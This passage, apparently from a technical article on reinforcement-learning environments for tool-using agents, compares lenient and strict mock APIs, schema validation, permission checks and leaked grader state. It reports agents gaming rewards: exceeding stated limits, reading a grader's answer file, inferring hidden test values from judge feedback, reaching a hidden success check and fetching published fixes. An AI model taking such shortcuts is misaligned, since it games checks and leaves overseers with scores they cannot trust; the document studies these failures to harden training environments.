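Although the model could read the limit throughout, training on the task reward taught it to exceed the limit. On some tasks, the untrained model committed no violations in the recorded attempts, but the trained model did. The penalty reversed this even though the tools remained as lenient as before, so a grader can largely substitute for a strict service. The penalty was less effective when Shen added it after the agent had learned to break the rules; violations fell but did not disappear.

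Penalties can also teach an agent to avoid actions that are allowed. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a model trained against an automatic check of its tool calls went from making 56.1% of forbidden calls to making none, in 41 matched situations. But it also stopped booking hotels and creating calendar events even when the rules allowed them, so part of its apparent obedience was just avoidance of those actions.

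A grader only catches what somebody thought to check. *Avalon-M1* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning across many environments, reports that many kinds of environment flaw first showed up in the agents' rollouts, not in code review. When one exploit was blocked, the agents often moved on to another. Even with a perfect grader, an agent gets no practice at handling refused calls if the mock API never refuses any.

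### Stricter environments in the mix

An agent may train on hundreds of environments, and any that refuse bad calls should discourage guessing. How many are needed depends again on the division by the standard deviation. Suppose some refund tasks use the stub and others use the strict service, and the agent can't tell which it is facing. With the division, one strict group offsets one permissive group, so training favors guessing if more than half the groups are permissive. Without it, one strict group offsets 19 permissive ones, so training favors guessing only if more than 95% are permissive.

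If the agent can distinguish permissive mocks from strict ones, perhaps by their tool descriptions, it can learn to guess with the permissive ones and look things up with the strict ones. It is then hard to predict how it will behave with a real service it has never seen.

Shen varied the share of training tasks that rewarded a violation. When every task did, the agent committed violations that beat the best lawful score in 81.3% of attempts at the external-service task. When only 25% did, the rate was 18.8% after the same amount of training, but after 128 updates it had reached 97.9%. The smaller share seems to have delayed the habit without preventing it.

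This is a weaker test of the objection than it sounds, because the other 75% of tasks authorised the extra requests. An agent that used the service heavily did well on every task in the mixture, so nothing discouraged heavy use. Shen's result shows that diluting a bad incentive is not enough, but it leaves open what happens when a substantial share of the tasks oppose that incentive.

*PhoneBuddy* (2026) found that agents that operate a phone did best after training on both real and imitation apps, and that neither alone was enough. But this finding concerns overall task success and doesn't separate the effect of errors from the effects of other differences between real and imitation apps.

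### Whether the habit survives a change of service

The last premise fits the evidence least well. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments with working databases and trained agents only on those. In these environments, the user is already logged in, and the databases have no authentication fields. The agents still generalised well to three benchmarks that the environments were not built for, so a gap in the training environments doesn't necessarily ruin an agent.

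An agent's average score can rise while one of its habits gets worse. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan trips, using several versions of the reward, then gave it a search tool and tested it on general-knowledge questions.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Trip planning, success | Questions, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Reward that adds up every partial score | 62.8% | 36.7% |
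| Reward for meeting whole groups of constraints | 58.9% | 42.9% |

The version that did best on trips was worse at answering questions than before reinforcement learning. Whatever it learned from the reward also affected how it used a different tool, and the drop didn't show in its training environment score. The drop could have many causes, though, and permissive tools are not an obvious one.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

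No published experiment appears to compare the same model trained on lenient and strict versions of one mock. The audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues supports the first two premises of the argument for some published tools. Shen showed that GRPO teaches an agent to break a stated rule when doing so earns more reward. But in his tasks a violation gets more work done, whereas a guessed order number only saves a turn. He also tested his agents on tools that don't enforce the rules, so his results don't show what a trained agent does when a service rejects its call.

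The missing experiment could borrow its design from *SEAL* (2026), which studied a different question, how to improve the tool interface during training. Its two agents started from the same checkpoint, trained on the same 400 tasks with the same number of rollouts per task, and were tested in the same unmodified environment. For the refund tool, one agent would train on a mock that checks order numbers and the other on a copy without the check. Both would be rewarded for the success message and receive the same penalty per turn. Both agents and the untrained model would then be tested on the strict version, to measure how often each guesses and how often it recovers from a refusal.

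Such an experiment could refute the argument. If the argument is right, the agent trained on the lenient mock should guess more than the untrained model. Its guessing should increase much more slowly if the developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. If turns aren't penalized, it should guess about as often as before training, while the agent trained on the strict mock should guess less. If the first agent still learns to guess more without that penalty, something other than the tie-break must be contributing.

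## Malformed arguments and strict schema validation

A developer building a strict mock has to decide which calls it should refuse. A call with an order number that doesn't exist is an easy case. Malformed arguments are harder because a mock can often convert them to the values that were probably intended, and several common libraries do this by default.

### Five kinds of leniency

Suppose a customer paid 40 for order A17 and wants 10 of it back. The correct call to `refund_order` gives the order number, the amount as a number, and a short reason. A lenient mock might also accept any of these:

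| Leniency | What the agent sends | What the mock does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unknown fields | An extra field, `"dry_run": true`, to preview the refund | Issues the refund |
| Converts strings to numbers | `"amount": "10,00"`, as much of Europe writes it | Removes the comma and refunds 1,000 |
| Fills in missing fields | No amount | Refunds the full 40 |
| Matches near-miss names | `orderId`, or a call to `refund` | Treats them as `order_id` and `refund_order` |
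| Accepts impossible values | `"amount": -10` | Reports success |

Some leniency is harmless, since an agent that writes `"10"` almost certainly means ten. The harm from other leniency depends on the real service. If the service rejects the misnamed `orderId`, the agent loses a turn and can correct the name. If the service, like the mock, ignores the invented `dry_run` field, the shop pays out a refund that the agent only meant to preview, and no error appears. A mock that rejected the field would at least have discouraged the agent from inventing it.

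(An ignored `dry_run` is not an Ignored Argument in Bellibatlu and colleagues' sense, because the tool's description never offered that field.)

### Libraries that are lenient by default

If the training code runs `refund_order(**arguments)`, Python raises an error when an argument is missing or unknown, but it never checks types, even if the function has type hints. Developers can easily lose those errors. Adding `**kwargs` to the function makes it accept any extra argument, and `arguments.get("amount", order["paid"])` turns a missing amount into a full refund.

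Many Python services leave the checking to Pydantic, a library that validates data against a class. This example shows three kinds of leniency in one call:

```python
class Refund(BaseModel):
    order_id: str
    amount: float
    reason: str = ""

Refund(order_id="A17", amount="10", dry_run=True)
# Refund(order_id='A17', amount=10.0, reason='')
```

The developer chose the empty default for `reason`. The other two are Pydantic's defaults. It converts a string that looks like a number, though it rejects "forty dollars", and it discards fields that the class doesn't define. Setting `strict=True` turns off the conversion, and `extra="forbid"` makes unknown fields an error.

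JSON Schema, the usual language for describing tool arguments, has different gaps. It doesn't convert types, so `"10"` fails where the schema requires a number. But a validator that follows the standard is lenient in these ways:

- It accepts extra fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false.
- It treats every field as optional unless the schema lists it under `required`.
- It looks for a `pattern` anywhere in the string, so a pattern for order numbers also matches "please refund A17 today" unless the developer anchors it at both ends.
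- It ignores keywords it doesn't recognise. A developer who types `minimun` instead of `minimum` gets no lower limit and, in many libraries, no warning.

Extra fields are allowed deliberately, so that a service can add a field without breaking every program that holds an older schema. This helps with data that programs receive from a service, but much less with instructions that an agent sends to one.

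These defaults probably affect published training environments. Wang and colleagues had a language model write their 1,000 environments with Pydantic request models. They told the model to leave out error handling and any "validation beyond types", and didn't tell it to use strict mode or ban extra fields. An environment written to those instructions would accept a negative refund unless the database had a rule against it. The team attributed 44% of the bugs they inspected by hand to unhandled edge cases in the input, such as missing checks for empty or out-of-range values.

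### The case for accepting bad input

Leniency toward malformed input has a respectable history. In his 1980 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel told implementers to be conservative in what they do and liberal in what they accept from others. Engineers call this the robustness principle. The early internet connected programs that many people had written from the same imperfect documents, so a machine that rejected every slightly odd message would have been unable to communicate with much of the network.

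A similar argument applies to agents, which may have only a few turns and lose one each time a call is refused. When the meaning of a call is clear, refusing it on a technicality helps nobody and can delay, for example, a customer's refund.

Martin Thomson and David Schinazi (2023) respond to the robustness principle in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9413. Their main objection is that tolerated faults spread over time. If receivers quietly accept a faulty message, the sender's developers never learn of the fault. Other senders may copy it, and eventually every new receiver has to accept it too, whatever the specification requires. Thomson and Schinazi recommend maintaining the specification and, in many cases, failing visibly so that somebody fixes the error. They don't object to tolerance that the specification calls for, such as ignoring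 unknown fields so that the protocol can be extended later.

The case for strict validation is even stronger in training, because training is meant to improve the agent that sends the calls. A tolerant payment service may help a deployed agent finish its task, but in training the same tolerance gives `orderId` and `order_id` the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the agent to use the correct name. Developers can make the mock strict and still keep the production service tolerant.

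### Checking a refund step by step

Here is a strict schema for the arguments of `refund_order`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z][0-9]+$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
    "reason":   {"type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 200}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
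}
```

A strict mock checks each call in six steps:

1. **Find the tool.** Text that isn't valid JSON fails here, and so does a call to `refund`.
2. **Check for required fields.** A call without an amount fails, where the lenient mock would have refunded the full 40.
3. **Check types.** The string `"10"` fails, even though its meaning is clear.
4. **Check allowed values.** An amount of −10 breaks the lower limit, and "headphones" doesn't fit the pattern for an order number. If the tool had a currency field, an enumeration (a fixed list of legal values) would do the same job.
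5. **Reject extra fields.** The call with `dry_run` fails.
6. **Check the stored data.** The order has to exist, the customer has to have received it, and the amount can't exceed what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds.

A schema validator can do steps 2 to 5 in one pass and report several errors together. It can't do step 6, because the limit of 40 is in the order table. The developer could add a maximum to the schema, such as 10,000, but that would catch only extremely large amounts.

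Step 6 also relies on the earlier steps. In JavaScript, the comparison `"forty dollars" > 40` is false, so a rule that refuses amounts above 40 lets the string through. Python raises an error for that comparison, but `float("nan")` converts the string "nan" into a special value meaning "not a number", and `nan > 40` is false. A mock that converted amounts this way would approve a refund of "nan" on any order.

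All six steps must happen before any data changes. Otherwise, the agent may read a refusal while the order table records a refund.

### Bare and detailed error messages

Suppose the agent sends "forty dollars" as the amount. The mock could return a bare message:

```json
{"status": "error", "message": "invalid tool call"}
```

It could also name the faulty field:

```json
{
  "status": "error",
  "field": "amount",
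  "expected": "a number greater than 0",
  "received": "forty dollars"
}
```

After the first message, the agent has to work out which of three arguments was wrong, or whether it used the wrong tool, whereas after the second it only has to write 40.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether this kind of detail helps. They built a small simulated software operation with logs, performance figures, configuration files and code, and asked an agent to diagnose or fix problems in it. The agent saw the tools in one of three forms: ordinary prose, a JSON Schema, or the same schema with detailed messages after invalid calls. They generated the prose and the schemas from a single contract for each tool, so every version contained the same constraints. This control matters because a schema often contains more information than the prose it replaces.

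The agent was Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. It attempted eight tasks, three times each, with limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps. Twelve runs timed out, which left 276.

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the schema | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that didn't help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
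| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schemas reduced invalid calls by 31%, but the agent replaced them with valid calls that were unhelpful. Some of the increase in unhelpful calls was inevitable, since only valid calls can count as unhelpful. The three kinds of bad call totaled 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. The average limit was about seven steps, so the agent wasted nearly all its steps in every version of the experiment.

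The detailed messages did not change any of these averages, even in the second decimal place. This is odd, because a different error message would normally change at least a few of the calls that follow it. Sigdel and Baral also planned to compare three levels of detail, from "invalid tool call" up to a list of legal values with a hint, but they report no results. The study tested only one tiny model, which never solved a task, so it can't establish whether detailed messages help an agent recover. It does show that an agent can get better at writing valid tool calls without solving more tasks.

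It is safer for a training mock to copy the real service's error messages, including the unhelpful ones, than to return more helpful ones. If the real payment service returns only "invalid request", an agent that has always been told which field is wrong will lack practice at finding it. If a message lists every legal value, the agent can also discover them by sending nonsense.

### What a check before the call can catch

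Several recent systems check a call before any tool runs. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which an agent can rehearse a plan before using real tools. A language model generates the tools' responses, but the argument checks would work equally well in a hand-written mock. Fixed rules first check that the tool exists, that all required arguments are present, that there are no unsupported ones, and that values match the types and any ranges, enumerations or formats in the schema. A helper model then looks for values that fit the schema but make no sense, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool needs the stock ticker "AAPL".

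Zhang and colleagues tested the checks on single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with three different helper models.

| Share identified correctly | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arguments | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Syntactic errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic errors | 71% | 69% | 63% |

The perfect score on syntactic errors is unsurprising, because fixed rules can catch them without the helper model. The first row matters more for training, because a check that sometimes rejected correct calls would teach the agent to avoid them. This check rejected no correct calls on the test. But it accepted about a third of the semantic errors, and the largest helper model did only slightly better than the smallest.

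A developer can tighten the schema so that rules catch some of these errors and no model has to judge them. The pattern in the refund schema, for example, always rejects "headphones" as an order number, but no pattern can detect that A17 is somebody else's order.

Better arguments also account for only part of an agent's success. Rehearsing in Gecko raised GPT-4o's overall score on the leaderboard from 76.93% to 84.62%. Removing the argument checks lowered accuracy by only 1.5%, which suggests that most of the gain came from Gecko's other feedback, such as simulated responses and comments on whether the plan had worked.

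In *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar check for small models. Their "schema gate" checks required fields, types and enumerations before a call runs. If a call fails this check, the gate sends a list of the errors to a repair routine, which first tries simple edits and then asks a language model to rewrite the arguments. The gate checks each repaired call, and the system allows up to five repairs per task.

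Gecko returns an error when a call contains an unknown field, while the gate drops the field and runs the call if the rest is valid. The agent that added `dry_run` would get an error from Gecko, but the gate would issue a real refund.

With the full system, Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.5% of the tasks on a benchmark of general-purpose tools, compared with 12.2% under the better of two standard methods. The system also sorts tools into the order the agent should use them, and Zhe and colleagues did not test the gate by itself. Removing either the sorting or the whole repair module lowered the success rate, so the gate may account for some of the improvement.

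In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) check a model's proposed tool calls between two attempts. Their method divides a long list of tools into groups and has the model propose a call from each group. It uses fixed rules to discard any proposal with the wrong tool name, argument names or argument types, and the model then chooses again from the remaining tools. With 20 tools to choose from, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on two benchmarks rose from 29.48% to 54.58%. Nobody has separated the effect of the check from the effects of the grouping and the second attempt.

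Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on written examples of the procedure, which select candidate tools, check them and make a final choice. They kept only the examples whose final call matched the reference answer. The trained model goes through these steps itself in a single response. This is a more promising use of validation for training than a gate that repairs calls outside the agent's main transcript, as Zhe and colleagues' does. Keeping repairs out of the transcript is sensible in a finished product because it avoids clutter, but in a training environment it would reward the agent for a correct call that it never wrote.

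### When any error ends the rollout

Wang and colleagues check every step of a rollout in their generated environments, which they call Agent World Model, against six rules:

1. Each of the agent's messages contains some reasoning, inside the proper tags.
2. The agent calls only tools that exist.
3. The arguments are valid JSON and fit the tool's schema.
4. The agent asks for the list of tools exactly once, before any other call.
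5. If the agent takes more than one turn, it makes at least one successful call besides that first request.
6. The server answers every call without an error.

Breaking any of the first five ends the rollout with a reward of −1. This penalty quickly made format errors rare and cut the average rollout time by about 27%. In a comparison without it, more than 20% of steps still had format errors after 50 training updates, and task completion levelled off below 40%.

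The sixth rule is different because the agent doesn't control whether the server returns an error. Breaking this rule also ends the rollout immediately. The reward is then 0 according to the paper's appendix, but the main text gives −1 for any rollout that ends early.

Ending the rollout after an environment error did little harm in Wang and colleagues' own training. Environment errors stayed at around 4%, and most were internal errors triggered by the agent's own behaviour. For example, an agent could easily crash a server that has no error handling by guessing an order number that doesn't exist. Ending the rollout discourages such guesses, but the agent never reads an error message or gets a second try.

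The rule becomes harmful if the service sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's calls. In the example of the customer who wants a refund for headphones but hasn't given the order number, suppose 5% of calls time out at random. An agent that looks up the order makes two calls and avoids a timeout in 90.25% of rollouts, while an agent that guesses, on a mock that accepts guesses, makes one call and avoids a timeout in 95%. If a completed refund earns 1 and a timeout earns 0, the careful agent averages 0.0475 less reward. That is almost the same as the penalty of 0.05 per extra turn in the earlier example, even though there is no turn penalty here. If a timeout earns −1, the gap doubles to 0.095.

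Longer tasks are much less likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took an average of 8.5 steps per task in these environments. If a quarter of calls failed, as in ClawEnvKit, an agent that needed eight calls would finish only 10% of the time.

Adding faults to such an environment would therefore teach the agent to make as few calls as possible, not how to recover from errors. The developer first has to change the sixth rule so that the agent receives the error and the rollout continues. The reward can then depend on what the agent does next. If the training system itself fails, for example because a server crashes, it makes more sense to discard the rollout than to score the agent on it.

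### What constrained decoding guarantees

Developers can also prevent malformed calls while the model is writing them. A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding works out from the schema which tokens could continue a valid call, and rules out the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(v)$ is the model's original probability for token $v$, the new probability is

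$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model is about to write the amount. It gives a probability of 60% to a quotation mark, which would begin a string, 30% to the digit 4, 2% to other digits, and 8% to other tokens that can't begin a number. Because the schema requires a number, constrained decoding rules out the quotation mark and those other tokens. The probability of a 4 rises to 0.30/0.32, or 94%.

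OpenAI's strict mode requires the schema to forbid extra fields and list every field as required, though a developer can make a field effectively optional by allowing it to be null. A completed call is valid JSON with the right field names and types. This guarantee covers only the parts of JSON Schema that the system supports, and it fails if the response reaches a length limit before the call is complete.

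Constrained decoding can't ensure that the values are correct, so it can't prevent the refund of 400. It would have removed every schema violation in Sigdel and Baral's experiment, but the agent probably wouldn't have solved any tasks, given how it used its valid calls.

Constraining the model's output to the schema can even encourage it to invent values. Suppose the model starts a refund call before noticing that the customer never gave an order number. Without constraints, it might omit the field or write "unknown", and a strict service would reject the call. If the output must match the pattern in the refund schema, the model has to write a capital letter followed by digits, which looks like a real order number and may even be one. Allowing null in that field lets the model indicate that the number is missing, as long as the service then rejects the call with a clear error.

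Constrained decoding keeps syntactic errors out of the agent's training rollouts, so the agent gets no practice at correcting them and may keep its underlying tendency to put quotation marks around numbers. This doesn't matter if the deployed agent uses the same constraints. If it will be deployed without them, at least part of its training should be done without them.

### When a mock is too strict

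A mock can also refuse calls that the real service would accept. Suppose the shop's real service treats the reason for a refund as optional, but the mock requires one. The agent learns to ask every customer why they want a refund, which adds a turn and annoys people. If the shop has started issuing order numbers with two letters, the pattern in the refund schema rejects them, and the agent may learn to wrongly tell customers that their order numbers are invalid.

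Some excess strictness is accidental. A developer might use JSON Schema's `multipleOf` keyword to require that amounts be whole cents, but this can reject valid prices because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for example, 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996, so a simple validator that requires multiples of 0.1 rejects 0.3. Storing amounts as a whole number of cents avoids the problem, if the real service does the same.

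Rules about the agent's conduct can be too strict as well. Wang and colleagues' agents were modestly weak on hallucination tests, which include requests that none of the available tools can satisfy. The team suspects that the format rules are responsible, because they always encourage tool use and penalise refusals. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on these tests fell from 76.42 to 70.80 after training. The evidence is thin, since the 4-billion-parameter model barely changed and the 14-billion-parameter model improved slightly. Still, an agent that must make a successful call in every longer rollout gets little practice at telling a customer it can't help.

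Real services are usually strict about some things and lenient about others. The original API from Stripe, a payment company, receives every value as text, so it has to convert "1000" into a number, but it rejects parameters it doesn't recognise. A mock built with Pydantic's strict mode would wrongly reject the text "1000", while one built with Pydantic's defaults would wrongly accept calls with unknown parameters. Many payment companies offer a test mode that moves no money. A developer can send it a few dozen malformed calls, record which ones it refuses, and make the mock refuse the same ones.

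If no such test is possible, it is usually safer for a mock API to be too strict about format than too lenient. An agent that always writes 40 as a number will also work with a service that accepts `"40"`, but an agent that writes `"40"` may fail with a service that doesn't. Other kinds of rules need more care, because a rule that blocks a legitimate request leaves the agent with no alternative call to learn.

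## Missing permission checks and exposed internal state

Suppose Ben opens a chat with the shop and asks for a refund on order A17, which belongs to Ana. The order number fits the schema's pattern, the order exists, Ana has received it, and the amount is no more than she paid. Even the strict mock issues the refund, because none of its six steps checks who is requesting it.

The same mock may also let the agent read data that no real service would expose, such as the grader's reference answer. Both gaps give the agent access it won't have in deployment.

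### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Authentication establishes who is calling, for example with a password. Authorization decides what that caller may do, such as claim refunds on their own orders only. (Web services usually report the two failures with different codes, 401 and 403.) Neither is much use without the other:

| What the mock checks | What happens when Ben asks for Ana's refund |
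|---|---|
| Neither | The refund goes through. |
| Authentication only | Ben proves that he is Ben, and the refund goes through. |
| Authorization only | The mock checks that A17 belongs to the customer named in the call. Ben says he is Ana, and the refund goes through. |
| Both | The mock refuses. |

The third row is an easy mistake to make. A developer who notices the gap may add a `customer_id` argument and compare it with the order's owner. But the model writes the arguments, and all it knows about the customer is what Ben typed. The identity has to come from the environment:

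```python
def refund_order(session, order_id, amount, reason):
    if session.customer_id is None:
        return {"status": "error", "message": "customer not signed in"}
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order["customer_id"] != session.customer_id:
        return {"status": "error", "message": "no such order on this account"}
    ...
```

The tool's schema leaves out `session`, so the model can't fill it in. The environment creates the session at the start of the rollout and sets the customer's identity only after a successful sign-in. The mock returns the same message for Ana's order as for an order that doesn't exist, so Ben can't use the message to find out which order numbers are real.

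A mock that issues Ben's refund is permissive only if the deployed service would have checked the customer itself. A company may instead give its agent a service account that can refund any order, and rely on the agent to establish who the customer is. The real payment service would then issue Ben's refund too, so the mock is accurate. An agent that requests the refund for Ben in this setup is a confused deputy, the security term for a program that misuses its own broad rights on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

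### Identity checks that exist only in the policy

In the τ-bench family of customer-service environments, the agent is in the position of that service account. τ²-bench gives the agent a written retail policy that requires it to identify every customer by email address, or by name and postcode, at the start of the conversation. The retail tools don't enforce this. The tool for cancelling an order takes only an order number and a reason. It rejects orders that are no longer pending, but it can't check which customer's chat the request came from. In the telecom domain, `refuel_data` checks the phone line against the customer number, but the agent supplies both, as in the third row of the table.

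Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a checker between the agent and τ²-bench's tools. They wrote the enforceable parts of the policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The checker takes its facts from the database and a log of earlier events, never from the agent's claims. With five Qwen models, it stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 268 acted on something the customer didn't own, and 411 came too early, mostly before the agent had identified the customer or read the record. (Agents that repeat a blocked call inflate these totals.)

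Without the checker, the same models executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 conversations. The count excludes forbidden lookups, and the calls broke various rules, not only those about identity. But they confirm that the tools carry out calls that the policy forbids.

Leaving permission checks out of a mock tool is defensible because it tests whether the agent follows a rule that nothing enforces. If the tool refused unauthorised users, the environment would hide whether the agent had thought to check who was asking. A deployed agent with a service account faces the same test. But the grader has to notice when the agent breaks the rule. Otherwise, rollouts that skip the identity check earn as much reward as rollouts that make it, and finish sooner, so training teaches the agent that the rule doesn't matter.

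τ²-bench's grader, which checks the final database and certain statements about the conversation, notices only some breaches. Ben's refund would change Ana's order, which the reference solution leaves alone, so the grader would fail it. But in most tasks the simulated customer is who they claim to be. An agent that skips the check with the real Ana changes the right order and gets full reward, unless one of the statements happens to cover the check. And an agent that reads Ana's address out to Ben changes nothing in the database at all.

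A developer could add impostors to the tasks. Suppose skipping the check saves a turn worth 0.05 in reward, as in the earlier example, and a share $q$ of customers are impostors whom the agent can't recognise without asking. The careful agent averages 0.95 and the careless one $1 - q$, so the careful agent scores higher once more than 5% of customers are impostors. That is enough for Dr. GRPO to favour checking. Under ordinary GRPO, as with the mixture of strict and permissive mocks, more than half the customers would have to be impostors, an unrealistic share.

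Grading the check itself is simpler. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), a benchmark of compliance tasks such as opening accounts, has a `require_before` rule type for steps that must come before others. Its verifier replays the rollout on a fresh copy of the environment and tests each rule against the data as it stood at each call. The environment also records who made each call, so no agent can sign for another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead uses a written standard to flag an agent that opens an account based on a name alone or skips a required security question, regardless of the final state of the database.

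Nobody appears to have measured whether training on τ²-bench weakens an agent's identity checks. The nearest evidence comes from Bao and colleagues' retail model. After training with a grader that ignored confirmations, the model mostly stopped asking again when an answer was inaudible.

Moving the rule into code is difficult in practice because an identity check doesn't belong to any one tool. *PolicyGuard* (2026) generates a checklist for each τ²-bench tool that changes data, but puts identity verification under general rules that span tools. A developer who writes a mock one docstring at a time can easily leave out the identity check. *PolicyGuard* also sends only data-changing calls through its verifier, so it wouldn't catch a lookup of Ana's address made before the identity check.

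### What an agent can read in training but not in deployment

Exposed internal state is anything an agent can read through the environment that a deployed agent could not. It comes in four kinds:

| Kind | In the refund example | The shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fields in responses | The order lookup returns a fraud score that the real service keeps to itself. | The agent refuses or pays by the score and never asks the customer what happened. |
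| Error messages that contain the answer | "Expected a refund of 35, received 40." | The agent sends the call again with 35. |
| Callable success checks | A function reports whether the task is complete. | The agent varies the refund until the function returns true. |
| Readable files of the task or grader | The reference solution is on a disk the agent can search. | The agent copies it. |

The last kind mainly concerns agents with a command line or a code interpreter, because an agent with only a refund tool can't search a disk.

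An agent that guesses an order number gets more reward than one that looks it up only because guessing saves a turn. Reading exposed state can increase the reward much more. On a task that the agent can't otherwise solve, reading the answer raises the reward from 0 to 1, so training favours it even without a penalty for extra turns.

An error message can be detailed without leaking anything. "Amount exceeds the sum paid" comes from the shop's order table, and the real service could return the same message. But "Expected a refund of 35" can only come from the grader's reference solution, which doesn't exist in deployment.

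### How often environments leak

*Avalon-M1* gives the largest count. Its developers trained one model across 147 environments and audited the rollouts every one to three days. They made 305 fixes in 114 repositories of environment code, and sorted the faults by mechanism. These are some of the categories, which overlap:

| Fault | Repositories with a fix |
|---|---|
| Reference answer, grading criteria or hidden test names in feedback, metadata or errors | 60 |
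| Repeat submissions graded again | 48 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | 34 |
| Honest work blocked, or results hidden from the agent | 23 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| Solution recoverable from files, version history or the network | 14 |
| Reward grows with the number of tool calls, or passive play pays as well as active play | 11 |

References usually leaked through features added for convenience. Some environments showed the agent exceptions so that it could retry, or copied whole results, including metadata, into the conversation. One coding environment returned the name and status of each hidden test after every failed submission. The developers limited this kind of feedback to correctness, scores and counts.

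The table counts repairs, so it doesn't show in how many of the 60 repositories an agent used what it could see. *Avalon-M1* reports scores with and without a shortcut for one coding environment. After the team removed the solutions from the version history, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit fetched the code or the published fix from the web. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

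Feedback can also reveal an answer indirectly. *EdgeBench* (2026), a suite of day-long tasks from ByteDance, includes a fluid dynamics problem whose judge originally returned the size of the error on each hidden case. One agent made more than 400 submissions and worked out the hidden values from the errors. It then submitted them as a lookup table and scored 1.000, while the best attempt that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In a walking-robot task, the judge always used the same random seed. One run scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 local trials. Both cases occurred while the tasks were being developed, and ByteDance revised or dropped the affected tasks, so they show what can happen but not how often.

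Agents can use exposed internal state even when they have other options and are following instructions. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write control programs for robots, and a separate judge grades each finished program on starting positions that the agent never saw. The team deliberately left the simulator's success check callable, as a signal for when to stop. On RoboLab, the hardest family of tasks, 47% of the graded programs by GPT-5.6-sol stopped or branched on that check, compared with 5% of those by Claude Opus 5. Opus more often relied on the simulator's files, parsing the scene description in 1,533 of 1,743 runs.

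Neither habit broke a rule or corrupted the final grade, since the judge used its own copy of the check. But a physical robot can't read an object's geometry from a file before picking it up. Wang and colleagues also tried to hide the success check in a pilot they later dropped, but two models found another way to reach it within one session. The models' weights never changed in these experiments, so reinforcement learning inside SEAR can't have caused either habit.

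Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks and logged every file they read or changed. In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and used it to finish in two tool calls, while solving the task as intended takes about eight. The answers were correct, so a grader that checked only the output would have passed the run.

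Every model took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks with the same weaknesses in the environment. This fits the incentives, since a shortcut saves more work when the honest solution is longer. The shortcut rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively, though increases that small could be due to chance. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

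### Hiding the answers

A mock can keep its responses minimal by listing the fields it may return, instead of the fields it must hide:

```python
VISIBLE = ("order_id", "items", "paid", "delivered")

def get_order(session, order_id):
    ...
    return {field: order[field] for field in VISIBLE}
```

With a list like this, new fields in the order table stay hidden by default. The list should match what the real service returns. If the real service returns the fraud score to the shop's agent, the mock should too, because the agent needs practice at not revealing it to customers.

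The grader needs stronger separation from the agent. *Avalon-M1* assumes that an agent with a command line can rewrite nearly anything in its sandbox, so it treats everything there as untrusted. It keeps reference answers on an outside server and adds hidden tests to the sandbox only when the grader runs them. *EdgeBench* likewise puts the judge in its own container. It also limits how often an agent may submit and reports less detail where detail could reveal the targets. These restrictions have a drawback, because the benchmark's agents are supposed to learn from rich feedback.

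Thaman measured four protections, separately and together. The rates are averages over all models and tasks.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or markers in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Grader's files out of the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict parsing, protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

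Each protection alone removed less than half of the exploits, but together they removed 88%. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most models that lost a shortcut could presumably do the work without it. (The 13 models' exploit rates on the standard tasks average 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably includes harder or longer tasks.) Thaman tested finished models, and nobody has reported what happens when a model trains in the hardened version from the start.

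### When permission checks block honest work

Hiding a grader's file removes nothing an honest agent needs, but a permission check also affects honest agents, because every legitimate refund has to pass it.

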